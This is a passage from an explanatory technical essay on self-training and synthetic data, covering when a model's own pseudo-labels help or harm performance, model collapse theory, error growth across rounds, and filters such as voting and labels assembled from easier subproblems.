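The ground-truth control is less vulnerable to these problems than any single peak. Chance can easily put one maximum at 500 examples instead of 2,000, but it is less likely to make the ground-truth curves keep rising past the self-labelled peaks on several datasets with both models. However, the ground-truth curves are also single runs.

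### Where did 2,000 confident examples come from?

Gu and colleagues set the default confidence threshold at the 90th percentile, which should keep the most confident tenth of the labels. The classification pools held at most 5,000 inputs, so the threshold should keep at most 500 labels. Yet six of the ten classification peaks came at 1,000 or 2,000 examples.

Tied scores probably explain the difference. One of the confidence measures is the share of the model's ten answers to the same question that agree, so it can take only ten values. If the model gives the same answer all ten times on 60% of the pool, the 90th percentile score is 1.0. The filter keeps every label that scores at least that, so it keeps all 60%, or 3,000 examples.

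There is some evidence that more than a tenth got through. In one set of runs on FewEvent, the filtered examples ran out above a prompt size of 1,000. The FewEvent pool cannot have held more than 4,236 inputs, so nearly a quarter of it must have passed. (The table above gives GPT-4o-mini's best size on the same dataset as 2,000, so the supply seems to have varied between runs.)

Running out of good examples could by itself make performance fall. As long as the extra examples come from one large group tied on confidence, label accuracy should stay roughly constant as the prompt grows. Once that group runs out, a larger prompt has to repeat examples or include less confident ones.

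The quality of the selection could also drop before that. For classification, the prompts drew evenly from each predicted label. With 77 banking intents, a prompt of 100 examples has one or two per intent, and a prompt of 1,000 has about 13. Examples of the rare intents run out first, and the prompt then fills with the intents the model predicts most often.

The translation pool had 997 sentences, so a filter that kept strictly a tenth of them would pass about 100. Gu and colleagues grouped similar sentences and picked the most typical of each group, but a prompt of 100 would use every sentence that passed the filter, so there would be no selection left to make. Six of the twelve translation peaks are at exactly 100 examples, though this may be a coincidence because only five sizes were tested. Still, a fall caused by running out of good examples would look the same as one caused by accumulated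 errors, and the ground-truth control cannot distinguish them.

### Correct examples can hurt too

Long prompts full of correct examples sometimes lower performance on other tasks and with other models. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2025), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, found that adding examples improves classification and summarisation but has no clear trend on translation or reasoning. The translation peaks are therefore weaker evidence about self-labelling than the classification peaks, because correct examples might not have kept improving translation either.

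Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer open models with up to 128 ground-truth examples in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*. On classification, including the bank messages, accuracy rose steadily as examples were added. This agrees with the control, though 128 examples is well below most of the classification peaks. On maths problems with worked solutions, models that answer without a separate reasoning stage gave unstable results that often got worse with more examples. Even the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 sometimes lost accuracy. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also answer without a separate reasoning stage, so a ground-truth control on maths might well have shown a fall.

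Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better. On geometry problems, Qwen3-14B went from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, and its reasoning got about a quarter shorter. A worked geometry solution is roughly 30 times as long as a bank message, so the 128 solutions are about as long as 3,800 messages, nearly twice the largest prompt in the classification experiments. Prompts of that length evidently don't prevent such a model from improving when the examples are correct.

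Chung and colleagues also tested the examples in five random orders. Order mattered little on classification tasks, but on reasoning tasks the results varied more between orders as the prompts got longer. A curve from a single run is therefore least reliable for long prompts of worked solutions, where a fall in performance would be most interesting.

*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that performance can fall even when the added material is good. As the prompt grew, accuracy on reasoning problems first rose and then dropped, eventually below that of a prompt with no examples. The paper attributes the drop to both the prompt's length and the distraction of examples that differ from the question. Accuracy follows the same pattern as self-labelled examples are added.

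*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) also found that performance rose, peaked and then declined as examples accumulated in the prompt, with a sharp drop past 900. A model with 14 billion weights held up better than one with 7 billion. When the examples were used to adjust the model's weights instead, performance kept improving as the data grew. With only a few examples, prompting was far more efficient, and three examples in the prompt worked about as well as training on 5,000. The decline seems to come from having to use so many examples in a single prompt.

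The control rules out prompt length as the sole cause for short-answer tasks on two 2024 models, but this result does not carry over to worked solutions. Experiments that train the model's weights on the extra examples avoid the length problem because the examples do not have to fit in a prompt.

### More self-labelled sums

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained ten small language models, each with 14 million weights and a different random seed, on correctly answered addition problems of up to ten digits. The digits were written in reverse, units first, which makes addition easier for this kind of network. The models' accuracy varied on 11-digit sums, which they had never seen, and Lee and colleagues divided them into a weaker group below 98% and a stronger group above it.

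Each model then answered a set of new 11-digit sums and trained on its own answers together with the original correct ones. The sets had 10,000, 50,000, 100,000, 500,000 or 1,000,000 sums. For the weaker models, larger sets led to lower accuracy on 11-digit sums and on 12-digit sums, which were new to every model. For the stronger models, set size had no clear effect.

A model that gets 95% of the sums right puts about 500 wrong answers into a set of 10,000 and about 50,000 into a set of a million, which is the same share. Lee and colleagues also repeated the smaller sets more often, to keep the total number of 11-digit examples seen in training the same. Each model was therefore trained on wrong answers about equally often, and only the number of different wrong answers grew with the size of the set.

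Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that a wider variety of wrong examples biases a model more strongly. A network may be able to memorise 500 wrong sums individually, but if 50,000 sums contain the same kind of error, it may be easier to learn the error as a rule.

This is better evidence than the prompt curves that self-labelled data itself can do harm, because the input length and the teacher stay fixed. But it covers only ten tiny models, one task and one round. The weaker models did worse as the sets grew, so their best set size was near the smallest one tried. The stronger models showed no clear loss or gain from a hundred times as much data.

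### A stream of blurred images

Su, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training*, studied test-time adaptation, in which a model keeps learning while it is in use. Their image classifier first learned from clean, correctly labelled photographs. It then received a stream of images with damage such as blur, noise and fog, and had to classify each one as it arrived. It trained on its own confident predictions along the way and saw no true labels for the damaged images.

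On blurred images from ImageNet-C, a set of damaged ImageNet photographs, self-training got worse after 10,000 to 20,000 images. So did TENT, a related method that adjusts a small part of the network to make its predictions more certain. Su and colleagues plotted the cumulative error, which averages over all the images so far, so performance on recent images fell more steeply than the curve shows. With invented numbers, an error of 75% over the first 10,000 images and 77% over the first 20,000 would mean an error of 79% on the second 10,000.

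In this experiment, adding data also adds rounds of labelling, because each batch of images changes the model that labels the next one. Repeated labelling might therefore have caused the decline here, but it cannot have caused the decline in the sums experiment, which had only one round.

Self-training still did much better than no adaptation, cutting the average error over 15 kinds of damage from 80.7% to 58.0%. But much of that gain does not depend on pseudo-labels. Updating only the network's normalisation statistics, the running averages it uses to rescale its internal signals, cut the error to 63.0%.

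Self-training lowered the error on all ten kinds of damage where the normalisation update alone gave error rates between 32% and 66%, from 53.2% to 43.9% on average. On the other five, which were three kinds of noise, defocus and a frosted-glass effect, the normalisation update left the error above 80%, and self-training raised the average from 82.7% to 86.1%. On the glass effect, the error after self-training was 91.9%, higher than the 90.5% of the classifier with no adaptation. The comparison between self-training and the normalisation update is rough, because self-training changes far more of the network.

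As with the sums, self-training hurt the weaker labellers, but the accuracy below which it did harm was much lower for images. A classifier that got about half the images wrong still gained from its own labels, while an adding model that got 95% of its sums right would have been among those that lost accuracy as they trained on more of their own labels.

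## Why can more self-labelled data stop helping or do harm?

In both the prompt experiments and the addition experiment, performance sometimes fell as the number of self-labelled examples grew. A few short formulas show when adding more of these examples should keep improving performance, when the gains should level off, and when performance should fall.

### Random flips only cost data

Take a task with two classes, and suppose a random process flips each label with probability *h*, whatever the input. A classifier with true error *R* disagrees with a label when the classifier is wrong and the label is intact, or when the classifier is right and the label has flipped. Its rate of disagreement is therefore

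$$R(1-h)+(1-R)h\;=\;h+(1-2h)R$$

With *h* = 0.2, a classifier with a true error of 5% disagrees with 23% of the labels, and one with a true error of 10% disagrees with 26%. The better classifier disagrees with fewer labels whenever *h* is below one half, so a learner can still pick the classifier that disagrees least with its labels (Diochnos, 2026, *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*).

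The flips do make good and bad classifiers harder to tell apart. The gap of 5 points has shrunk to 3, and in general it shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*h*. The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of the gap, so *n* labels with random flips do the work of about

$$n(1-2h)^2$$

clean ones. At a flip rate of 20%, 10,000 labels are worth about 3,600 clean labels. At 40% they are worth 400, and at 50% they are coin tosses and worth nothing. Below 50%, doubling the number of labels still doubles the useful number, so anyone with enough data can make up the loss.

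Diochnos also covers a model in which chance decides which labels an adversary may alter, and the adversary decides whether and how to change them. Learning then needs no more examples than it does with random flips, because the adversary cannot concentrate its changes on particular inputs. An adversary that can choose which labels to change, up to a fixed limit, is far more dangerous. Diochnos gives an example in which a fairly modest limit still lets the adversary lead the same learning method to a catastrophically bad classifier.

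### More data teaches a systematic error more exactly

A teacher's errors are concentrated on certain inputs, which chance prevents in the adversary's case. Let *h*(*x*) be the flip rate for input *x*. A student with plenty of data learns the true label only where *h*(*x*) is below one half. If the teacher always gives the same answer to the same input, *h*(*x*) is either 0 or 1. The formula for useful sample size gives *n* in both cases, so where the teacher is wrong, every pseudo-label counts fully towards the wrong answer.

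Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, give a simple inequality for how much of a teacher's error a student inherits. Let *r* be the share of pseudo-labels that are wrong, *L* the share on which the student disagrees with the pseudo-label, and *R* the student's true error on the same examples. Then

$$|R-r|\le L$$

When the student and a pseudo-label agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the student's error rate can differ from the pseudo-labels' by at most the rate at which they disagree. If 5% of the pseudo-labels are wrong and the student disagrees with 1% of all pseudo-labels, its error rate is between 4% and 6%.

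A student can therefore outperform its teacher only by disagreeing with it. In the A-and-B example, the student moved the dividing line and so reclassified about 2.4% of the messages, roughly three quarters of which the teacher had got wrong. The student disagreed because it could only draw a line halfway between two averages, and no such line reproduced the teacher's labels. A large neural network doesn't have this restriction, so more pseudo-labels will usually bring it closer to the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones.

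### The bound and its floor

Shin and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the student's error. They study models that label a hard problem by combining their own answers to easier parts of it, but the theorem applies to any pseudo-labels:

$$R\;\le\;2r+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{2n}}+t$$

- *R* is the student's true error on the kind of examples that pass the filter.
- *r* is the share of wrong labels among the pseudo-labels that pass the filter.
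- *H* is the set of functions the student could turn into, and |*H*| is how many there are. The set must be finite and must include the correct function.
- *n* is the number of pseudo-labelled examples, drawn independently.
- δ is the probability that the guarantee fails because the sample was unlucky.
- *t* measures how far training stops short of the best possible fit to the pseudo-labels.

The proof starts with the correct function, which disagrees with the pseudo-labels exactly where they are wrong, at rate *r*. A student that fits the pseudo-labels at least as well as the correct function will disagree with them at a rate of at most *r* plus the square-root term for sampling variation and *t* for imperfect training. By the inequality above, its true error is at most *r* higher than that disagreement rate.

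Suppose there are a million possible students, δ is 0.05, 5% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, and training finds the best fit, so *t* is 0. The limit on the error is then 0.29 with 1,000 pseudo-labels, 0.16 with 10,000 and 0.12 with 100,000. More data shrinks only the square-root term, so the limit never goes below 0.10, which is the simplest form of the error floor.

The bound is tighter when the teacher is itself one of the possible students, as it usually is when a model labels data for a successor of the same type. Some possible student then fits the pseudo-labels perfectly, so the disagreement *L* is at most the square-root term plus *t*, and the trained student's error must be within that distance of *r*. In the example above, the student's error is within 1.9 points of 5% with 100,000 pseudo-labels and within 0.6 points with a million, and it approaches the teacher's error as the data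 grows.

The bound also cannot guarantee that direct self-training will help, because it is never below the model's current error. When a model labels examples with its own direct answers, its current error on them is exactly *r*, and the bound is at least 2*r*. Self-training can still help, as the A-and-B example shows, but this theorem doesn't explain why. Shin and colleagues need the theorem for labels that are more accurate than the model's direct answers, which combining easier answers can provide.

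Another gap is that the theorem covers only examples like those that passed the filter. If the filter keeps 60% of the inputs and the error limit on those is 0.12, the student could still be wrong on all the rest, so the limit for the whole population is 0.47. A stricter filter lowers *r* and therefore the floor, but leaves more of the population with no guarantee.

The formula is an upper limit that falls as *n* grows, so it predicts a plateau rather than the drop in performance that occurred in the prompt experiments.

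### How a plateau becomes a fall

The bound applies to a student that learns only from pseudo-labels. In practice, the student also learns from a seed set, which extra pseudo-labels dilute. The following invented example shows this dilution on its own.

Suppose the task is to estimate an average from 16 true labels, each with random noise of variance 1. A teacher adds *N* pseudo-labels with the same amount of noise, but all of them are too high by the same amount *b*. The student takes the plain average of everything. The pseudo-labels make up a share *N*/(16 + *N*) of the data, so they shift the average by that share of *b*, while the noise averages out over all 16 + *N* labels. The expected squared error is

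$$b^2\left(\frac{N}{16+N}\right)^2+\frac{1}{16+N}$$

As *N* grows, the first term increases and the second shrinks. With no pseudo-labels, the error is 1/16, or 0.0625. The last column of the table is for a different way of combining the labels, explained below.

| Pseudo-labels | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.2 | *b* = 0.3 | *b* = 0.3, best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
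| 8 | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.052 | 0.048 |
| 50 | 0.021 | 0.038 | 0.067 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.038 | 0.076 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.040 | 0.088 | 0.037 |
| Unlimited | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.037 |

With a bias of 0.1, the error falls steadily towards 0.01. With a bias of 0.3, it is lowest at 8 or 9 pseudo-labels and then rises towards 0.09, and from the 37th pseudo-label on it is higher than with no pseudo-labels at all. With a bias of 0.2, the error rises only from its minimum of 0.038 to 0.040, so an ordinary experiment would probably show a plateau.

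For 16 true labels, the error curve turns upwards if *b* is above about 0.18, and the error ends up higher than with no pseudo-labels if *b* is above 0.25. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of true labels. With 160 true labels and a bias of 0.1, unlimited pseudo-labels raise the error from 0.006 to 0.01. This may partly explain why Sanders and colleagues' speech system gained nothing from its own labels once a fifth of the data had true ones. In practice, more true labels should also produce a better teacher, with a smaller *b*, so the effect is weaker than the formula suggests.

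The example assumes that the teacher knows something the 16 labels do not contain, for instance from a language model's original training. If the teacher had learned only from those labels, its bias would equal their average error, and adding its pseudo-labels would never reduce the error below 0.0625. The example also treats learning as averaging, which only crudely describes what a language model does with a prompt, so the peak at 8 or 9 cannot be used to predict the peak sizes in the hundreds or thousands that Gu and colleagues measured.

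Dilution does not seem to explain the fall in the addition experiment, because Lee and colleagues kept the total number of self-labelled sums seen in training constant. The fall fits better with the other effect, in which a model learns an error more exactly from more data.

### Giving pseudo-labels less weight

The student in the example goes wrong by counting a pseudo-label the same as a true one. It could instead average each group separately and then combine the two averages, with weight *a* on the pseudo-labels and 1 − *a* on the true labels. The best weight is

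$$a=\frac{1/16}{1/16+b^2+1/N}$$

With a bias of 0.3 and unlimited pseudo-labels, the best weight is 0.41, which gives an error of 0.037. The last column of the table shows that, with the best weight, adding pseudo-labels always helps a little until the gains level off.

The weight γ in the usual self-training formula does the same job. The right weight depends on the teacher's bias *b*, which is unknown. We can estimate *b* as the difference between the average pseudo-label and the average true label, but with 16 true labels that estimate has a standard error of 0.25, nearly as large as the bias. Self-training is used when true labels are scarce, so *b* is hard to measure accurately.

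### Strong model collapse

In the dilution example, the share of synthetic data rises while the number of true labels stays fixed. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied the case where synthetic and true data grow together and the share stays constant. "Model collapse" is the loss of performance in models trained on other models' output.

Their main setting is linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from *d* input variables by giving each variable a weight. Real and synthetic examples have the same kind of inputs, but the synthetic labels come from a slightly different set of weights. When there are many more examples than variables, the expected squared error on real data is approximately

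$$\sigma^2\frac{d}{n}+p^2c^2$$

where σ² is the variance of the random noise in the labels, *n* is the total number of examples, *p* is the synthetic share, and *c*² is the average squared gap between the synthetic and the true answers. This is the dilution formula again, with *p* in place of *N*/(16 + *N*) and *c* in place of *b*. More data removes the first term and leaves the second, so the error stops falling unless the synthetic share goes to zero.

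Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that as little as 1% of synthetic data can be enough for larger and larger training sets to stop improving the model. The formula supports this, but the effect is small at 1%, because the floor is proportional to the square of the synthetic share and so equals *c*²/10,000. If the gap *c*² is as large as the noise, the floor matches the ordinary sampling error only once there are 10,000 examples for every input variable, which most training sets never reach. The number of examples needed per variable falls to 100 at a synthetic share of 10%, and to four at 50%.

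Giving real and synthetic data separate weights doesn't solve the problem in this setting. Dohmatob and colleagues found that the best weight for the synthetic data goes to zero as data becomes plentiful. In a simulation with 10,000 real examples and 100 variables, the best choice was practically to discard the synthetic data. Similarly, in the averaging example, the best weight *a* goes to zero as the number of true labels grows. Pseudo-labels with a fixed bias are valuable only when true labels are scarce.

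Dohmatob and colleagues also studied model size in their theory, by passing the inputs through a fixed random layer of adjustable width and training only the weights after it. When the synthetic data was close to the real data, the widest models did best. When it was poor, a medium width was best, because wide models reproduced more of the difference between the synthetic and real data. Very wide models, with more weights than training examples, became more robust again but could still be harmed.

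Experiments on real networks only partly fit this picture. On handwritten digits, a two-layer network trained on a mixture of real and synthetic labels improved more slowly as the data grew, then stopped improving. Networks trained only on synthetic labels did worse the wider they were. For language, a small GPT-2 model (124 million weights) was trained on simple children's stories and then wrote more of them. Mixing these into the training data slowed the next model's progress, but Dohmatob and colleagues expected a plateau and did not observe one. A language model had also written the "real" stories, so this experiment measured the difference between two models' writing. Among models trained only on the synthetic stories, larger ones did better than smaller ones with less than about 10 billion tokens (word fragments) of training data and worse with more than about 30 billion.

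Synthetic data can do harm even without a wrong labelling rule. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, studied a model that counts how often each token follows a given context, so its only errors come from finite samples. They found that keeping real data in training prevents the collapse that occurs without it, and they estimated how much synthetic data is safe. Their formula allows an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the amount of real data. For a vocabulary of 65 characters, a million real samples and a permitted total shift of 0.1 in the probabilities, it guarantees safety for just 8 synthetic samples. This limit is far too strict, because by ordinary sampling arithmetic a thousand synthetic samples would make up only a tenth of a percent of the data and shift the probabilities by less than 0.0003.

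### Rephrased web text and synthetic textbooks

The largest test of these predictions is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), which trained more than 1,000 language models from scratch, with up to 3 billion weights and up to 200 billion tokens of text. Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, wrote the synthetic part of that text. For some of it, the model rephrased web pages in the style of an encyclopaedia or as questions and answers. For the rest, it wrote new textbook chapters from only keywords or outlines taken from the web.

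At the larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same test loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text on its own was no faster than web text. Textbook text on its own was clearly worse, and so was a mixture containing two-thirds textbook text. The best share of encyclopaedia-style text was about 30% at every scale tested, while the best share of textbook text was often below 5% for the smaller models and data budgets.

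Kang and colleagues estimated a floor for the loss by fitting a curve that falls towards a constant as models and data grow. The constant was lower for every mixture with synthetic text than for web text alone, and lowest for the mixture that was one-third encyclopaedia-style text. Strong model collapse would produce the opposite result. However, these floors are extrapolations, and the fitted curve can only fall as data grows, so it would not reveal an eventual rise in loss.

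One explanation is that the theory assumes the real data comes from exactly the source on which the model is tested. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text and tested on other collections, including Wikipedia articles, so the web text was biased too. Two sources with different biases can do better together than either does alone. If the "true" labels in the averaging example were 0.2 too low and the pseudo-labels 0.3 too high, a mixture with 40% pseudo-labels would have no bias. The word statistics don't confirm the simplest version of this explanation, since the web text was closer to the test collections than any synthetic text was. Kang and colleagues suspect a more complicated trade-off between quality and diversity.

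They read the textbook results as largely consistent with model collapse, but the timing fits poorly. Strong model collapse should do little damage while data is scarce and more once it is plentiful, because the error floor matters only after the sampling error has shrunk. The textbook text instead did most of its damage at small data budgets, and for models with a billion weights, a mixture with one-third textbook text overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens. The results for model size are closer to the theory, since a high share of synthetic text hurt larger models more, and the advantage of the one-third mixture seemed to shrink as models grew.

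This is indirect evidence about self-labelling, because the model that rephrased the text was larger than any of the models trained on its output, and the rephrased text kept content that people had written. It shows that synthetic text need not put a harmful floor under the error, but not that a model's own labels would be equally harmless.

### Training on synthetic data first

If the floor comes from mixing, changing the order of training might remove it. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) studies this in a setting much like that of Dohmatob and colleagues, in which a biased teacher labels real inputs. The model learns by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training in small steps, and sees each example once.

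When real and synthetic examples come in random order, the error settles at a floor proportional to *p*² times the squared gap between the teacher and the truth, as before. When all the synthetic examples come before the real ones, the error goes to zero as the total amount of data grows without limit and the synthetic share stays fixed. In the mixed order, synthetic examples keep pulling the weights towards the teacher's answers until the end of training. When they come first, they only determine the weights at the start of training on real examples, which gradually removes their effect.

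Li and Zou found the same contrast in simulations with 5,000 variables, in a small image classifier and in a language model. Under mixing, larger models again had a higher floor, because a small model can represent only part of the teacher's error. The analysis assumes that real and synthetic inputs look alike, so it doesn't cover a model that also writes the inputs.

The synthetic stage is useful only if it gives the model a better start. Li and Zou work out exactly when it does for a model with a single weight. Let *g* be the distance between the initial weight and the true one, *b* the teacher's bias, σ² the variance of the noise in the pseudo-labels and *M* their number. The synthetic stage lowers the final error if and only if

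$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{M}<g^2$$

If the teacher's bias is 0.3, the noise variance is 1 and the model starts 0.4 from the truth, the model needs at least 15 pseudo-labels to improve. If it starts only 0.2 from the truth, no number of pseudo-labels will help, because the teacher's bias is larger than the model's starting error.

The benefit or damage from the first stage also depends on how much real data follows, because each real example shrinks that effect. The two-stage result therefore relies on real data growing along with the synthetic data, but in self-training the seed set usually stays the same size.

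In the averaging example, suppose the student starts from the average of unlimited pseudo-labels, which is 0.3 too high, and then takes one step for each of its 16 true labels, moving 5% of the way towards that label. After 16 steps, 44% of the starting bias remains, and the expected squared error is 0.038. Steps of 2% and 10% give errors of 0.052 and 0.054. All three errors are lower than the 0.0625 from true labels alone and the 0.09 from mixing everything together. The best nearly matches the 0.037 from ideal weighting, which is as far as changing the order can go with 16 true labels. Pham and colleagues' student uses the same order, training on true labels only at the end.

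## How do errors grow from one round to the next?

When the student of one round labels the data for the next, it passes on its errors. An illustrative formula shows how far they can grow:

$$e_{t+1}=a+g\,e_t$$

Here *e* is the share of wrong answers, *t* is the round number, *a* is the new error added each round, and *g* is the inherited share, the number of errors the next model makes for each error its teacher made. Suppose the first model is wrong on 1% of inputs and *a* is 0.01. If *g* is 0.8, each new model corrects a fifth of the errors it inherits. The error rises to 1.8%, then 2.4%, and settles near 5%, where the corrections cancel the new errors. If *g* is 1.2, the error reaches 10% after five rounds and about 32% after ten, and keeps growing.

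The inherited share can exceed 1 if the student extends a mistake to inputs that the teacher got right, or if the problems get harder each round. In the A-and-B example with nine A messages in ten, the errors of 2.3%, 3.0% and 3.5% fit the formula with *a* = 0.015 and *g* = 0.65, so with more rounds the error would level off at a little over 4%. In real training, *a* and *g* are not constant, and both depend on the task, the starting model and the filter.

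### Sums that grow by one digit per round

Lee and colleagues' weaker addition models lost accuracy as they trained on more of their own sums, but another of their networks learned to add much longer numbers over dozens of rounds. It first trained on 2 million correct sums of up to 16 digits, written with the units digit first. In each round it answered 50,000 sums one digit longer than before, then trained on those answers and all the earlier data. Half of the training examples came from the newest batch, and the researchers did not remove wrong answers. After some 80 rounds the model was almost always right on sums of up to 100 digits, although it had never trained on a true label for a sum longer than 16 digits. Networks that started by copying or reversing strings of up to 10 digits reached more than 120 digits in about 100 rounds.

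When sums are written with the units digit first, each digit of the answer depends only on two input digits and a carry, so a rule that works at 16 digits also works at 17. In the usual order, the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the far end of the number, so the model has to use more of the input as the numbers get longer. When Lee and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on its own labels for sums in the usual order, starting from 10 digits, accuracy fell after a few rounds and then collapsed.

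This collapse has been called an error avalanche. Wrong labels for sums of one length make the model worse at the next length, so the labels it writes there are even worse. Even with the units digit first, the model's accuracy on the next length was usually lower than the accuracy of the labels it had just learned from. Some of that gap comes from the extra digit, which makes the problem harder whatever the labels are.

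### How much error starts an avalanche?

To find out, Lee and colleagues first looked at the mistakes the model made by itself. Most wrong digits were off by one, and both wrong and missing digits clustered near the end of the answer, which in reversed writing holds the largest place values. They then added artificial errors to the labels at the end of round 5 or round 20, let the loop run for five more rounds, and measured the accuracy. The errors came in four kinds:

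- a random number of the same length as the correct answer,
- changes of one up or down in the last three digits,
- one to three digits missing from the last three positions,
- changed digits and missing digits together.

The loop tolerated errors up to a certain level and then crashed. The three kinds of error that imitated the model's own mistakes did more harm than random numbers. Models also tolerated more errors at round 20 than at round 5. One likely reason is that they extrapolated further with each round, scoring above 99% on more unseen lengths, so a bad batch at one length was less able to override the rule they had learned.

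Another experiment compared random errors with the model's own. After eight rounds on sums of 11 to 18 digits, Lee and colleagues replaced some of the 19-digit labels with random numbers of the right length. The model still did well when 80% of the 19-digit labels were wrong. It did worse when it trained on its own labels with about the same share of errors. In the formula, *g* is small for random errors and larger for the model's own errors, because the student can learn the model's errors as a rule.

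The model also memorised many of its mistakes. On 19-digit sums that it had answered wrongly and then trained on, its accuracy fell further as the rounds continued. Yet it often went on to solve longer sums correctly, apparently treating the wrong examples as exceptions. The same difference, between memorising 500 odd cases and learning a faulty rule, may explain the results on the size of the self-labelled set. A model can carry many individual errors from round to round without an avalanche as long as they don't form a pattern that it applies to new inputs.

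Average accuracy can hide such a pattern. Random 20-digit sums almost never need a carry in every position, so Lee and colleagues built a test that included such sums. After ten rounds, the model that wrote the units digit first still got nearly all of them right, while the model that wrote the digits in the usual order got 80% right.

### Discarding short answers and voting

The wrong answers were often too short because the model had dropped digits or skipped steps. For ordinary sums, Lee and colleagues therefore discarded any answer more than two characters shorter than the longest in its batch, a filter that needs no true labels. With this filter, the loop ran for 60 rounds, and accuracy stayed above 98% on sums of up to 70 digits.

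The filter's success may depend on the starting model. Shin and colleagues repeated the method with two models that had learned sums of 3 to 7 digits and could already add 8-digit numbers. After 16 rounds, each using numbers one digit longer, the models could add 9-digit numbers but no longer ones. Most labels were wrong from ten digits on, and a length filter cannot detect a wrong sum that has the right number of digits. So self-training with a length filter keeps working only while the model can add numbers one digit longer than those it trained on and most of its mistakes are answers with too few digits.

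Multiplication needed a stronger filter. The models wrote out the intermediate steps, started with problems of up to 5 by 5 digits, and lengthened one number by a digit in each round. Without a filter, accuracy on 6-by-6 problems was only 13.7% after seven rounds. Lee and colleagues then trained five models from different random seeds and kept an answer only if at least four models agreed on it. On 5-by-6 problems, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were right. Since only 31% of all the answers were correct, the vote can have kept at most a third of them.

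Voting worked better than the length filter, and combining them worked best. Together they gave near-perfect accuracy on 6-by-6 problems after seven rounds and on 9-by-9 problems after 31. The gain came from the disagreement between the models, not from the extra labels. A single model that produced five times as many labels and kept them all did worse than it did with the smaller number. Voting worked less well on unseen sizes when the five models trained on one shared set of self-labelled data, probably because shared data makes their mistakes more alike.

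In the maze experiments the model had to find the shortest path between two points in a network of 30 junctions. It started with paths of up to 9 steps and added one step per round. Without a filter, the labels got worse each round and the loop collapsed. When three models had to agree on a path, the loop continued to 30 steps. Lee and colleagues also tried a verifier, a program that checked whether each move followed an existing connection and whether the path ended in the right place. Requiring agreement worked about as well as the verifier. Checking only the end of the path was much less effective than checking the moves.

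With a faster schedule, the model reached 10-by-10 multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41. Each round included every problem size on which the model already scored above 99%. Choosing those sizes required test scores, which depend on true answers. Without true answers, one has to guess how much harder the next round can safely be, and too large a step produces many wrong labels.

### Building labels from easier problems

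Another way to keep the labels accurate is to have a program assemble them from the model's answers to easier parts of the problem. Shin and colleagues, whose bound on the student's error covers any kind of pseudo-label, tested this on three tasks. One was to find the longest run of a repeated digit in a string. For a string of twenty digits, the model can find the longest run in each half, and the program keeps the longer of the two. The other tasks were adding numbers block by block and finding a route through a chain of rooms. After training, the model had to answer the whole problem in one go.

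On the longest-run task, the share of correct labels among the model's direct answers fell from 87.1% in the first round to 54.9% in the eighth. The assembled labels stayed above 96% correct throughout. The fall in the direct labels does not mean that the model was getting worse, because the strings grew from 20 to 83 symbols in the meantime. The starting model got only 37% of the 83-symbol test strings right, so by the last round its successor was probably better at that length than the starting model had been. Training on direct labels did help overall, but far less than training on assembled ones:

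| Task and test sizes | Starting model | Trained on direct labels | Trained on assembled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes through 2–13 rooms | 0% | 0% | 80.9% |
| Sums of 8–23 digits | 0% | 0% | 93.7% |
| Longest run in 11–83 symbols | 59.8% | 75.9% | 97.6% |

The approach also worked with a language model of 2 billion weights that had to write chains of text-processing commands. In the first round, 90.6% of the assembled labels were right, against 7.9% of the direct ones. By the third round, when the chains were longer, accuracy had fallen to 80.6% for the assembled labels and, proportionally much further, to 0.5% for the direct ones.

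Shin and colleagues found three ways in which assembled labels fail. One is that the parts are wrong. A label for a route through several rooms is right only if the route through every room is right, so the accuracy of the starting model matters a great deal. They trained starting models for different lengths of time and ran the same twelve rounds from each:

| Starting model's accuracy on one room | Wrong labels, 2 rooms, first round | Wrong labels, 13 rooms, last round |
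|---|---|---|
| 79.9% | 38.1% | 77.1% |
| 90.4% | 17.5% | 48.5% |
| 95.0% | 10.3% | 32.2% |
| 99.4% | 1.2% | 4.7% |

The model that started at 99.4% ended with an average accuracy of 80.9% on 2 to 13 rooms, and the one that started at 79.9% ended at 19.4%. The gap between them grew from 19.5 points on the easiest problem to 61.5 points on the harder ones. The first-round figures follow from multiplying the accuracies on single rooms. The weakest model in the table was wrong on 21.4% of the single rooms that went into its labels, so it should get two rooms in a row right 62% of the time, which leaves 38% of the labels wrong.

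Labels are also wrong when the rule for combining the parts is wrong. To add 1160 and 2245 in two blocks, the model adds 11 and 22 to get 33, and 60 and 45 to get 105. Joining them gives 33105, but the right answer is 3405, because a carry should have crossed the boundary between the blocks. Better answers to the parts cannot fix this. As the numbers grew longer and were split into more blocks, the share of correct labels fell from 38.0% to 3.2%, and the trained model averaged only 33.5% accuracy on sums of 8 to 23 digits. Rejecting every problem with a carry across a boundary raised its accuracy to 93.7%. The model trained on the remaining problems could still do many sums with such carries, perhaps because it had learned how carries work from those inside the blocks.

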